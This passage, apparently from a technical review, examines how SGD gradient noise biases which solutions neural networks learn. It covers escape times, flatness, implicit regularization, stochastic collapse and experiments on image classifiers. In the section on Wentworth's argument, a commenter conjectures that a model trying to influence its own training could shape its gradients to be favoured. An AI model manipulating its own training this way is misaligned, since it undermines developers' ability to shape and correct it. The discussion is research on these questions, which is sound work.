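Under heavy-tailed noise, the time the parameters take to escape a valley depends on its width but not its depth. At a tail index of 1.1, doubling the width makes the escape take about 2.1 times as long. Under Gaussian noise, the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so doubling the height squares the exponential factor.

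Şimşekli and colleagues proposed this to explain how SGD could find wide minima in a feasible number of steps. The explanation assumes that every parameter has alpha-stable noise with the same index, and later measurements of the noise across batches count against that assumption. Even for alpha-stable noise, *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier* (2023) finds that the formula describes the average escape time well only when the noise is very weak. It also finds that as the index approaches 2, the escape time approaches the Kramers result, in which the barrier's height is what matters.

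SGD may escape minima quickly even when its noise has finite variance. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) considers normal noise whose variance grows with the squared distance from the minimum, the same kind of noise that gave the parameters heavy tails in linear regression. With this noise, the escape time grows as a power of the barrier height rather than exponentially.

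A more basic doubt applies to every version of the theory. Şimşekli and colleagues themselves cite observations that SGD does not cross barriers, except perhaps at the very start of training, and that the bottom of the loss landscape is nearly flat in most directions whatever the batch size. If so, much of the effect of noise occurs within a connected region of good solutions, and escape formulas explain little of it.

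### The rescaling objection

Even if noise leads to flat minima, flatness may not determine what the network does. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$. So if we multiply every weight in one layer by $k$ and divide every weight in the next layer by $k$, the network computes the same function. But the curvature with respect to the first layer falls by a factor of $k^2$, and the curvature with respect to the second rises by the same factor.

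Since $k$ can be any positive number, every minimum with some curvature has equivalents whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues prove that for these networks this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero layers, so the definition counts all such minima as equally flat.

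One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't change. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) does this with path values, the products of the weights along each route from an input to an output. In the earlier model that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, the only path value is $ab$, which is 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that other kinds of rescaling, such as rescaling neurons one at a time, can still change flatness measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

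Another reply is that sharp copies can exist without training ever reaching them. Dinh and colleagues' theorems describe which parameter settings exist, but SGD might consistently end at a particular one of the equivalent settings. This is a good answer to the claim that flatness is meaningless, but it doesn't justify inferring behaviour from flatness, because all the equivalent settings make the same predictions.

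### The implicit penalty on gradient size

The escape calculations treat training as a continuous path with noise added. Real training takes steps of finite size, and this has an effect of its own. Imagine moving continuously downhill, with the direction updated at every instant. Over a time $\eta$ the gradient $G$ changes as the parameters move, and to second order the path ends at

$$\theta - \eta G + \frac{\eta^2}{2}HG.$$

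A gradient step ignores the change and lands at $\theta - \eta G$. Relative to the continuous path, it has moved an extra $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}HG$. Because $2HG$ is the gradient of $\|G\|^2$, the extra movement is what a penalty on $\|G\|^2$ would produce. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, therefore describe full-batch gradient descent as continuous descent on a modified loss:

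$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|G\|^2.$$

A one-parameter example shows how good the approximation is. Let the loss be $\theta^2/2$, start at $\theta = 1$ and use a learning rate of 0.2. One gradient step lands at 0.8. In the same time, continuous descent reaches 0.819 on the original loss and 0.8025 on the modified loss. To measure the penalty in real runs, researchers need to compare a full-batch step with the continuous path. Comparing it with $-\eta G$ gives exactly zero, as *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, because the two are identical.

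So far this involves no gradient noise. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD that uses each of $N$ training examples once per pass. They averaged over the possible batches and their order, and found that the average outcome of a pass follows

$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|G\|^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(C).$$

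Only the last term depends on batch size. For a large dataset, it is proportional to the noise scale $\eta/B$, and it penalizes parameters at which the gradients of individual examples differ. With the full batch, $B = N$ and the term vanishes.

The noise favours some solutions over others only if the disagreement between examples' gradients varies with the parameters. In the model that predicts $a+b$ and is trained on labels 0, 4, 2 and 2, the total variance $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is 4 at every setting of the parameters, so the penalty is constant and no setting is favoured. Suppose instead that a model predicts the product $ab$, and that half the labels are 0 and half are 2, so the best prediction is 1. The derivatives of an example's loss are $(ab-y)b$ and $(ab-y)a$, where $y$ is the label, and their total variance is $a^2+b^2$ when $ab = 1$. Among the positive settings that satisfy this condition,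 the variance is smallest at $(1,1)$, so the noise favours balanced parameters.

Unlike escape, this mechanism changes the path of descent, so training can arrive at a different point on the valley floor. Barrett and Dherin note that their penalty does not help gradient descent leave a local minimum, since the gradient is zero there and every local minimum of the original loss is also one of the modified loss. With SGD, a minimum of the original loss may not be a minimum of the modified loss. Unless the model fits every example, the gradients of individual examples still differ at a minimum, and the batch-size term can move the minimum.

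Smith and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They added the penalty explicitly to the loss, with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of the learning rate, and trained at a very small learning rate of $2^{-9}$. Test accuracy improved, and the best coefficient was $2^{-6}$, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. Including the penalty also reduced the benefit of a large learning rate.

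Their other test separates the penalty from the amount of noise. They took $n$ small steps on each batch, with a total length equal to one normal step. To first order, this produces the same noise as ordinary SGD but makes the implicit penalty $n$ times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for $n = 16$, even though the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates. Part of the drop occurred because a larger $n$ also lowers the maximum size of the small steps at which training stays stable. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the noise scale $\eta/B$ alone determines the outcome.

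The derivation has a serious weakness, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that $N\eta/B$ is small, but with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a batch size of 32 and their best learning rate of $2^{-6}$, it is about 24. The formula also breaks down near the largest stable learning rate, where training starts to oscillate. The successful tests suggest that the penalty describes a real effect in these networks, but the terms the derivation omits could be large.

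Later work complicates the claim that SGD always favours small gradients. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analyses several steps of SGD for one particular sequence of batches rather than averaging over possible sequences. It finds an additional term that training can reduce either by aligning gradients with those at the first step or by making gradients larger, which works against the penalty on large gradients. That penalty was derived for plain gradient steps, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) gives the separate derivation that Adam needs.

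### Why a useful weight can die out

The penalty describes the average effect of noise. When the noise is proportional to a weight, the average can be badly misleading. Consider

$$d\theta = \mu\theta\,dt + s\theta\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a normal random kick with variance $dt$. The first term makes the weight grow at rate $\mu$, and the second multiplies it by a random factor. Random multiplication loses ground. For example, a weight that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends at 75% of where it started, although the two changes average to zero. In continuous time this loss occurs at a rate of $s^2/2$, so the logarithm of the weight drifts at $\mu - s^2/2$. The weight dies out whenever $\mu$ is below $s^2/2$, even though a positive $\mu$ means that the loss favours growth.

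With $\mu = 0.3$ and $s = 1$, the drift is −0.2. After 50 units of time, the median weight is about 0.00005 times its starting value, and only about 8% of runs end with a larger weight than they started with. But the mean over all runs has grown by a factor of about three million, because a few runs have enormous weights.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, point out that neural networks have many weight settings where the noise shrinks to zero like this. One example is a hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, with an activation function that maps zero to zero. The gradient for its incoming weights passes through the outgoing ones, and the gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its output, so both are zero for every example and no batch can change the weights. If the weights are small but not zero, both the gradient and the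 noise are roughly proportional to them. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights are another example, because every batch changes them identically and so they stay identical. In both cases, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

Their condition for being drawn to such a place, in one dimension with the place at $\theta = 0$, is

$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D''(0) > 0,$$

where $D$ is half the noise variance per unit of time and is proportional to $\eta/B$. The first term can be negative if the noise is strong enough, so SGD can settle at a local maximum of the loss. For example, the loss $(\theta^2 - 0.3)^2/4$ has minima near ±0.55 and a local maximum at zero. With noise $s\theta$ and $s = 1$, almost every run ends at the maximum.

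Chen and colleagues also analyse how this affects learning in a two-layer linear network trained on the noisy outputs of another network. The data contain several independent patterns of different strengths. At learning rate $\eta$ and noise amplitude $z$, the network fails to learn any pattern with strength below $\eta z^2/2$. If $\eta z^2 = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, so a pattern of strength 0.8 survives and one of strength 0.3 dies out. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the weaker pattern can grow again, but it starts from almost nothing. The longer the high learning rate lasted, the longer the recovery takes. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why a long period at a high learning rate helps image classifiers even after the loss has stopped falling.

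This analysis bears more directly on behaviour than flatness does, because it describes which patterns a network keeps. But the network keeps the patterns that are strong relative to the noise in the training data, so it would keep a strong shortcut feature and might lose a weaker feature that the developers wanted it to use. The analysis also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, the noise has a convenient structure and the network's starting weights line up with the patterns in the data.

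In trained image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts, but changing the batch size had complicated effects on their number. That doesn't fit easily with a theory in which the learning rate and batch size matter through their ratio. The learning-rate effect may also not be due to noise alone, since a higher learning rate changes other aspects of training too.

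### Balance between layers and noisy labels

In the model that predicts $ab$, the labels keep the product near 1, so neither parameter can die out. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ can, however. A little algebra shows that one step of SGD multiplies it by exactly

$$1 - \eta^2 r^2,$$

where $r$ is the average prediction error on the batch. Full-batch gradient descent soon brings $r$ to zero, and the difference then stays wherever it is. With labels of 0 and 2 and a batch size of 1, $r$ stays near ±1 even at the best prediction. At a learning rate of 0.01, a model that starts at $(2, 0.5)$ loses half of the difference in about 7,000 steps and goes on towards $(1,1)$. Doubling the batch size halves the speed but doesn't change the destination.

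Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. When a rescaling leaves the loss on every example unchanged, noise moves the parameters along the line of equivalent settings towards a single balance point, wherever on that line they started. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the noise in the two rescaled groups of parameters is equally large at the balance point. Full-batch steps of finite size have the same tendency, but Ziyin and colleagues found that models reach these points much more easily with gradient noise.

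This supports one reply to the rescaling objection, since noise selects one of the equivalent settings. The selected setting isn't always the flattest. In experiments with a two-layer linear network, noise led to flatter solutions for some data distributions and sharper ones for others. The movement is along a line of settings with the same loss on every example, so it doesn't by itself change how well the model fits any data, but it can change how later training proceeds.

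Labels that contradict each other supplied the noise in the product model. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study what happens when the experimenter adds such noise on purpose. They consider models that can fit every example and add either $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each label, chosen afresh at every step. Without the added noise, SGD would stay at any perfect fit, even one that generalizes badly. With it, the parameters keep jiggling around the valley floor, with about the same variance in every curved direction. The average loss over the jiggling is higher where the floor is more sharply curved, and the parameters slide along the floor to where it is lower. For small learning rates, this amounts to training on

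$$L + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

In the product model the trace is $a^2+b^2$ on the valley floor, so this penalty is the same as the one in Smith and colleagues' formula. At larger learning rates, the largest curvatures count for more than their share of the trace.

Damian and colleagues prove that SGD comes near a point where the gradient of the modified loss is zero, in a number of steps polynomial in the accuracy required. This point need not be the flattest solution. The theorem assumes a smooth model, a learning rate below the stability limit and a start close to a solution with zero loss. The result is unusually clear evidence that noise alone can select among solutions with zero loss, but it concerns noise that the experimenter adds.

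### Sparse solutions in a simple network

In the examples so far, noise has mostly moved parameters among settings that compute the same function. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) gives a case where noise changes the function. The model is a weighted sum of input features in which each weight is a difference of two squares, $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and training adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$. There are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

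For full-batch training in very small steps, earlier work had found that the starting size $\alpha$ of the parameters determines which solution training reaches. Of the weights that fit the training data, a large $\alpha$ leads to those with the smallest sum of squares, and a tiny $\alpha$ leads to those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tend to be sparse, meaning mostly zero. For example, if the only training example has features $(2, 1)$ and label 2, the smallest sum of squares is at $\beta = (0.8, 0.4)$ and the smallest sum of absolute values is at $(1, 0)$. Both fit the example, but for an input with features $(0, 1)$, the first solution predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.

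Pesme and colleagues prove that SGD acts as if training had started from a smaller $\alpha$. For feature $i$ with mean square $m_i$, the effective starting size is

$$\alpha_i \exp\left(-2\eta\, m_i \int_0^\infty L\,dt\right).$$

The integral is the total loss accumulated over training. If the exponent is −2, a starting value of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.014. Slower convergence makes the integral larger and the solution sparser. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 features, only 5 of which mattered, SGD found solutions closer to the truth than full-batch training did, in some cases more than ten times closer.

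The proof replaces SGD with a continuous process whose noise has a simplified covariance, and it requires a sufficiently small learning rate and data that some set of weights can fit perfectly. Pesme and colleagues also expect the difference to disappear when the starting parameters are very large. Noise isn't necessary for the effect, since full-batch training from the smaller starting size would give the same solution. The feature that survives in the two-feature example is the one with the larger value, so the sparser solution would be worse if that feature were a shortcut.

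### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general bias in *SGD's Bias* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He compares the parameters to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. The grain moves quickly through the warm region and slowly through the cold one, so it spends more of its time where the water is cold. In the same way, SGD should drift towards parameters with low gradient noise. The equation for how the probability of each position changes over time contains a term that acts like an extra drift of

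$$-\frac{\eta}{2B}\,\nabla\cdot C,$$

where $\nabla\cdot C$ measures how the noise covariance changes from place to place. In the product model this equals the push from Smith and colleagues' batch-size penalty exactly. In general the two differ. With only one parameter, for instance, Wentworth's term is twice as large.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that uneven diffusion doesn't always lead to uneven concentration. At a constant temperature, air is no denser deep inside a pile of rocks than outside it, even though molecules that wander in have trouble getting out. He speculated that it might matter whether the size of a random step depends on conditions at its starting point or at its destination.

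Wentworth replied with the example of a random walk between numbered states. If the walker is equally likely to go either way but leaves one state at four times the rate of the next, it spends four times as long in the second state. The rock pile is different because molecules also enter it slowly. Byrnes accepted this. SGD also supports Wentworth's argument, because it computes each batch gradient at the current parameters, before taking the step, so the noise depends on where the step starts.

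The word "drift" can mislead, because noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the average step. Wentworth agreed that the effect might be a more than even chance of moving one way. In the example of the dying weight, the weight shrinks in most runs while its mean across runs grows. The random walk also takes time to reach its steady state, and training may stop long before then.

Wentworth suspected that the bias favours networks with a modular structure that mirrors the structure of their environment. The intuition is that a network keeps parts that are always useful but loses occasionally useful ones while they aren't helping. He said he had little theory or evidence about what the bias favours beyond low gradient noise. Another commenter, adamShimi, raised the more worrying possibility that a model trying to influence its own training might make the gradient nearly the same for every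 example, which a bias towards low noise could favour. Both suggestions are conjectures about what low-noise networks look like, and the mathematics doesn't show which is right.

### From flatter parameters to one goal rather than another

Any of these theorems would support a claim about values only if three more conditions held. The noise must change the function the network computes, which movement between rescaled copies does not. The change must affect situations where the two candidate dispositions lead to different actions, and it must be large enough to outweigh the starting parameters and the rest of the training data.

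The hardest step is to show that the mathematical property ranks the two dispositions. To predict from gradient noise whether the agent among the spheres would learn to follow the bot or the correct order, one would need to know which policy has the smaller Hessian trace, the smaller gradient variance or the sparser weights. Without calculating these quantities, one can argue for either policy. Following the bot may seem simpler because the agent only has to track one object, but a network that already represents the order of the colours might need only a small change to use it.

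Quintin Pope, in a roundup of papers on the inductive biases of SGD, describes the same gap in another branch of the theory. The neural tangent kernel describes how easily a network near its current parameters can learn different functions. Researchers can use it to rank functions by frequency, meaning how rapidly their output varies with the input. Pope thinks it is very hard to use this or any other formalism to describe a bias towards deception, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) or particular values. He proposes studying the kernels of pretrained language models, since pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn and so easier to compare. He had found no paper that tried this.

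"Simpler" can also mean different things. Pope discusses an experiment in which networks learned a simple linear feature that classified most of the data and then memorized the exceptions, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. The networks' solution was simpler when measured by the complexity of the main feature, but not when measured by the length of a full description. A language model's representations come from its training data, so which of two dispositions is simpler for it may depend more on what it has already learned than on the noise.

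## Experiments that remove, add or reshape the noise in image classifiers

Training an image classifier takes little enough compute that experimenters can do it many times and vary the gradient noise directly. They have shrunk the noise with larger batches, removed it, replaced it with artificial noise and added more. Most of these experiments measure accuracy on test images that resemble the training images. A few measure which features the network uses, which is closer to the question of what it has learned to do.

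### The large-batch generalization gap

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues compared small and large batches on six networks. Four were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and two were fully connected, one trained on MNIST and the other on speech recordings. The small batches had 256 examples and the large ones had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They used Adam for both batch sizes, ran each setting from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

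Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six networks. The drop was small on MNIST (from 98.03% to 97.81%) and largest for the deeper CIFAR-100 network (from 63.08% to 57.81%). Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop.

Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness by letting each parameter move by up to 0.001 plus 0.1% of its own size and searching for the highest loss within that range. On MNIST, the loss rose by about 0.01 around the small-batch solutions and by about 2 around the large-batch ones. They concluded that large batches have too little noise to push the parameters out of sharp minima. But across their networks, the difference in sharpness poorly predicts the difference in accuracy. The large-batch solution on MNIST was 167 times as sharp as the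 small-batch one and 0.2 percentage points less accurate, while for the shallower CIFAR-100 network it was only 9 times as sharp but 3.1 points less accurate.

The larger batches also meant fewer updates per pass. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) argued that this was the real cause of the gap. In a 44-layer network trained by SGD with momentum, they found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size. At that rate, going twice as far takes the square of the number of updates. They also found that more time at a high learning rate improved the final network even after training and validation errors had stopped changing. Training until the loss stops improving therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights have moved far enough.

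To close the gap, they first raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which keeps the noise covariance of each step, $\eta^2C/B$, the same. They also changed batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the batch. Because small batches make these statistics noisy too, they computed the statistics on small subsets of each large batch. Together, these two changes could shrink the gap from 5% to 1–2%. When they also trained the large-batch runs for as many updates as the small-batch runs, the gap disappeared.

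The remedy restored the noise, because the large-batch runs took as many steps as the small-batch runs, with the same noise covariance in each step. In another version, Hoffer and colleagues left the learning rate unchanged and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with a mean of 1 and a variance proportional to the batch size. This worked about as well. Adding other kinds of noise, such as random changes to the labels, did not reduce the gap, and they point out that such noise has a different covariance structure. The experiment therefore shows that large batches are harmless if the noise and the number of updates are maintained, not that a network trained with little noise generalizes equally well.

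The best-known success of large-batch training also kept the noise scale $\eta/B$ unchanged. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes runs on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, that used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. The learning rate in those runs started low and then rose to a value proportional to the batch size. Accuracy does seem to suffer when the batch is too large for the learning rate to be raised in proportion, as in Smith and colleagues' comparison at equal numbers of updates. The number of updates therefore probably explains much of the original gap, and reduced noise explains a smaller part that appears at very large batch sizes.

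### Full-batch training with explicit regularization

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the batch noise entirely in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training modern convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They reached accuracy comparable to SGD's, but had to train for more steps, limit the size of large gradients and add an explicit penalty on gradient size, like the one SGD applies implicitly.

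This is strong evidence that batch noise isn't necessary for good accuracy on CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence that noise has no effect, because the penalty was meant to replace one of the noise's effects. It also leaves open whether networks with the same accuracy rely on the same features.

### Noise of equal size but different shape

Zhu and colleagues' experiments come closest to isolating the structure of the noise. They started from the small clothing classifier described earlier, after full-batch gradient descent had fitted every training label, including the random ones. From this one solution they continued training in several ways, always with a learning rate of 0.07. One run used ordinary SGD with batches of 20. The others used the full gradient plus artificial normal noise, in most cases with the same total variance as SGD's noise. Zhu and colleagues tried these shapes:

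- isotropic noise, both at the matched strength and at whatever constant strength worked best;
- independent noise in each parameter, with the variance that SGD gives that parameter;
- noise in the 20 directions where SGD's noise is largest;
- noise in the 20 sharpest directions of the loss;
- noise in the single sharpest direction.

SGD and the last three kinds of noise moved the network to flatter solutions with better test accuracy. With isotropic noise or independent noise in each parameter, the network stayed near the sharp solution. The independent noise gave every parameter the right amount of noise but lacked the correlation between parameters, which concentrates the noise in a few directions.

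The starting point, data, learning rate and total variance were the same in these comparisons, so the shape of the noise must explain the difference. However, noise with the same total variance can put different amounts into the sharp directions. In a network with 11,330 parameters, isotropic noise puts less than 0.2% of its variance into any 20 directions. The difference may simply depend on how much noise falls in the sharp directions.

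They repeated part of the experiment with VGG-11, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They used a version without batch normalization, which would have complicated the noise. SGD again reached better test accuracy than full-batch training with no noise, isotropic noise or independent noise. Testing the other noise shapes required too much computation at this size, so the results for the larger networks don't show whether artificial noise of the right shape would match SGD.

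### Injected heavy-tailed noise

Wang and colleagues had found that the natural noise in similar classifiers was light-tailed, so they made it heavy-tailed to see whether that would help. At each step they estimated the noise by subtracting a large-batch gradient from a small-batch one. They multiplied this estimate by a heavy-tailed random number, added the result to the gradient and clipped the whole step to a maximum length.

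The clipping is meant to make wide valleys harder to leave than narrow ones. If no step is longer than $b$, leaving a valley whose rim is at distance $r$ takes at least $r/b$ large jumps, rounded up. Large jumps are rare, and several close together are much rarer. In a one-dimensional example with a tail index of 1.2, Wang and colleagues show that as the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks, the escape time grows as $\eta^{-1.2}$ when one jump is enough, $\eta^{-1.4}$ when two are needed and $\eta^{-1.6}$ when three are needed. At a learning rate of 0.001, each additional jump makes escape take about four times as long, ignoring constant factors.

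They trained networks on three tasks. Within each task, every method used the same learning rate and number of updates. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Clothing, some labels random | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch | 68.66% | 82.87% | 69.39% |
| Small batch | 69.20% | 85.92% | 74.42% |
| Small batch, clipped | 68.77% | 85.95% | 74.38% |
| Heavy-tailed noise, not clipped | 64.43% | 38.85% | 40.50% |
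| Heavy-tailed noise, clipped | 70.06% | 88.37% | 75.87% |

The first two rows are a cleaner test of noise size than the original large-batch experiments, because the learning rate and number of updates were equal and both methods had fitted the training data perfectly long before training ended. Small batches gained 0.5 to 5 points. Since the learning rate was not tuned separately for the large batches, this gain may overstate what noise contributes in a well-tuned run.

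Clipped heavy-tailed noise added another 0.9 to 2.5 points. A variant of the method also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.54% to 90.67% under more realistic training, with randomly altered copies of the images and a falling learning rate. But the multiplied noise is larger in total, and the comparison doesn't include light-tailed noise of the same total size, so the gain could come from more noise rather than heavier tails. Another difference is that the heavy-tailed runs finished with 5,000 large-batch updates to help them settle.

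The results give another reason not to treat flatness as a measure of performance. On SVHN, the network trained with unclipped heavy-tailed noise ended in a region about three times as flat as the one small-batch SGD reached, but it classified only 39% of test images correctly.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, found that the same increase in noise can help one network and harm another. They varied the noise scale $\eta/B$ and a factor $\alpha$ that multiplies the network's output. When $\alpha$ is large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes to its weights and behaves almost like a linear model built on its random starting features, which is called the lazy regime. When $\alpha$ is small, the weights have to change a lot and the network learns new features.

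The networks learned to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST and animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. The researchers used the hinge loss, which becomes zero once every example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. All successful runs therefore ended at the same training loss, so differences between them can't be explained by some having learned less. The researchers varied the noise scale by changing the learning rate, with the batch size fixed at 16 or 64. Changing the learning rate normally changes the step size as well as the noise, but they checked that their batches were small enough for training to depend only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

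With 1,024 training images, networks that learned features did best at a fairly high noise level, proportional to the highest level at which training was still stable. In the lazy regime, more noise made the CIFAR-10 network worse, while the MNIST network got slightly worse at first and then improved just before training became unstable. With more training images, the lazy CIFAR-10 network also began to improve at high noise. The noise level at which improvement began was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so quadrupling the data about halved it.

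In the lazy CIFAR-10 network, a smaller $\alpha$ improved performance but more noise harmed it. These results contradict a simple reading of Pesme and colleagues' theorem, in which SGD acts as if training had started from smaller parameters.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the effect of noise by how it delays the end of training. Suppose a linear classifier has weight $w$ on the one informative input and weight $v$ on an irrelevant one. A training example lies 0.1 on the correct side of the true boundary, its irrelevant input is −1, and fitting it requires a score of at least 0.01:

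$$0.1\,w - v \ge 0.01.$$

If the irrelevant weight $v$ is 0, an informative weight of $w = 0.1$ is enough. If noise has pushed $v$ up to 0.1, $w$ must reach 1.1, and if $v$ is 0.2, $w$ must reach 2.1. Both weights grow, but the ratio $w/v$ hardly changes, going from 11 to 10.5. More data can raise the ratio because it usually includes examples closer to the boundary. When $v$ is 0.1, an example at a distance of 0.05 requires $w = 2.2$, which doubles the ratio to 22.

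In a deep network, this extra growth can move the weights far enough from their starting point to change the features, which takes the network out of the lazy regime. Consistent with this, the total change in the weights grew roughly in proportion to the noise scale, and the lazy networks began to improve at about the same total change regardless of training set size.

### How closely SGD matches random sampling

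These experiments all change the noise and look for a difference in the result. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked how much SGD itself affects which functions a network learns. If we repeatedly set a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data, some functions turn up much more often than others. Mingard and colleagues compared these frequencies with how often SGD training finds each function.

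The experiments used simplified tasks so that functions could be counted. In the main experiment, a fully connected network learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. A "function" was the list of labels the network gave to 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$ possible lists, or about $10^{30}$.

To estimate the probability that SGD finds a function, they trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each at the end of the first pass with perfect training accuracy, and counted how often each list appeared. (Other experiments used as few as 10,000 networks.)

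The probability under random sampling is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit it. Direct sampling is hopeless, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. But when a network's layers are very wide and its weights are random, its outputs on any set of images approximately follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. There is a formula for conditioning such a distribution on the training labels. For networks trained with squared error, Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the conditioned distribution, converted the outputs to labels and counted the lists. For cross-entropy they had to approximate $P(f)$ and $P(S)$ separately, which was less accurate.

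The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. A few tens of functions, out of $10^{30}$, made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on clothing images and for a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because of the way parameters map to functions, not because of a special property of SGD.

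Optimizer settings had effects that were described as second-order. With Adam and cross-entropy, average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% at a batch size of 128. The rise from 32 to 512 is tiny compared with 30 orders of magnitude, but it more than doubles the error rate. With squared error, larger batches generalized better instead. Because training stopped at the first perfect pass, runs with different batch sizes also made different numbers of updates, so the noise may not be the only cause.

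The agreement does not directly test gradient noise, because every run had new starting weights as well as a new batch order, and the estimate combines the effects of both. A noise-free optimizer might match the random sampling just as well. Mingard and colleagues note that full-batch gradient descent generalizes about as well as SGD when it can be made to converge.

They also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which here describes full-batch training of an infinitely wide network in infinitely small steps. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 66% of SGD's probability. Two ways of training can therefore have similar accuracy but get different images wrong. They suspect that the tiny steps caused the difference.

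The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, so a network could classify them correctly using either a shortcut feature or the intended one. This is the experiments' main limitation as evidence about what a network learns when the training data leave its behaviour open. To find out which feature a network uses, experimenters have to look inside it or test it on images in which the two features indicate different classes.

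### Weights on irrelevant inputs

In one experiment in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) trained networks to output the sine of the sum of the first few inputs, with the other inputs irrelevant. They used the same starting weights for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD at several batch sizes. All the networks reached a similar loss. With small batches, the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs shrank towards zero, but with full-batch training they remained.

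The full-batch network had also learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs, but in later layers. Once the later layers stop using a neuron, its incoming weights get no gradient and stay where they are. If the labels are noisy or the model can't fit them exactly, SGD keeps perturbing the later layers, and these first-layer weights gradually shrink toward zero, as in stochastic collapse. For a simple two-layer linear network, Beneventano and colleagues prove that this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $B/\eta^2$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

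This experiment isolates batch noise well, since the starting weights were the same and the final losses were similar. It mainly shows a change in where the network discards information, and the change in the network's behaviour may be small. Gradient noise also cannot remove some irrelevant weights. The corner pixels of MNIST images, for example, are blank in every training image, so the weights on those pixels get no gradient from any batch. They shrink only if the developer adds weight decay. Without it, the network may react to a mark in the corner of a later image, whatever batch size it was trained with.

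### Learning rates and shortcut features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested behaviour directly, using images in which a shortcut feature and the intended feature disagree. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label in 97.5% of the training images but was unrelated to the label in the test images. In another, each image contained a dim digit that determined the label and a brighter one that usually agreed with it. Except with a pretrained model, they trained at a constant learning rate, usually with batches of 100, until the network fitted every training image.

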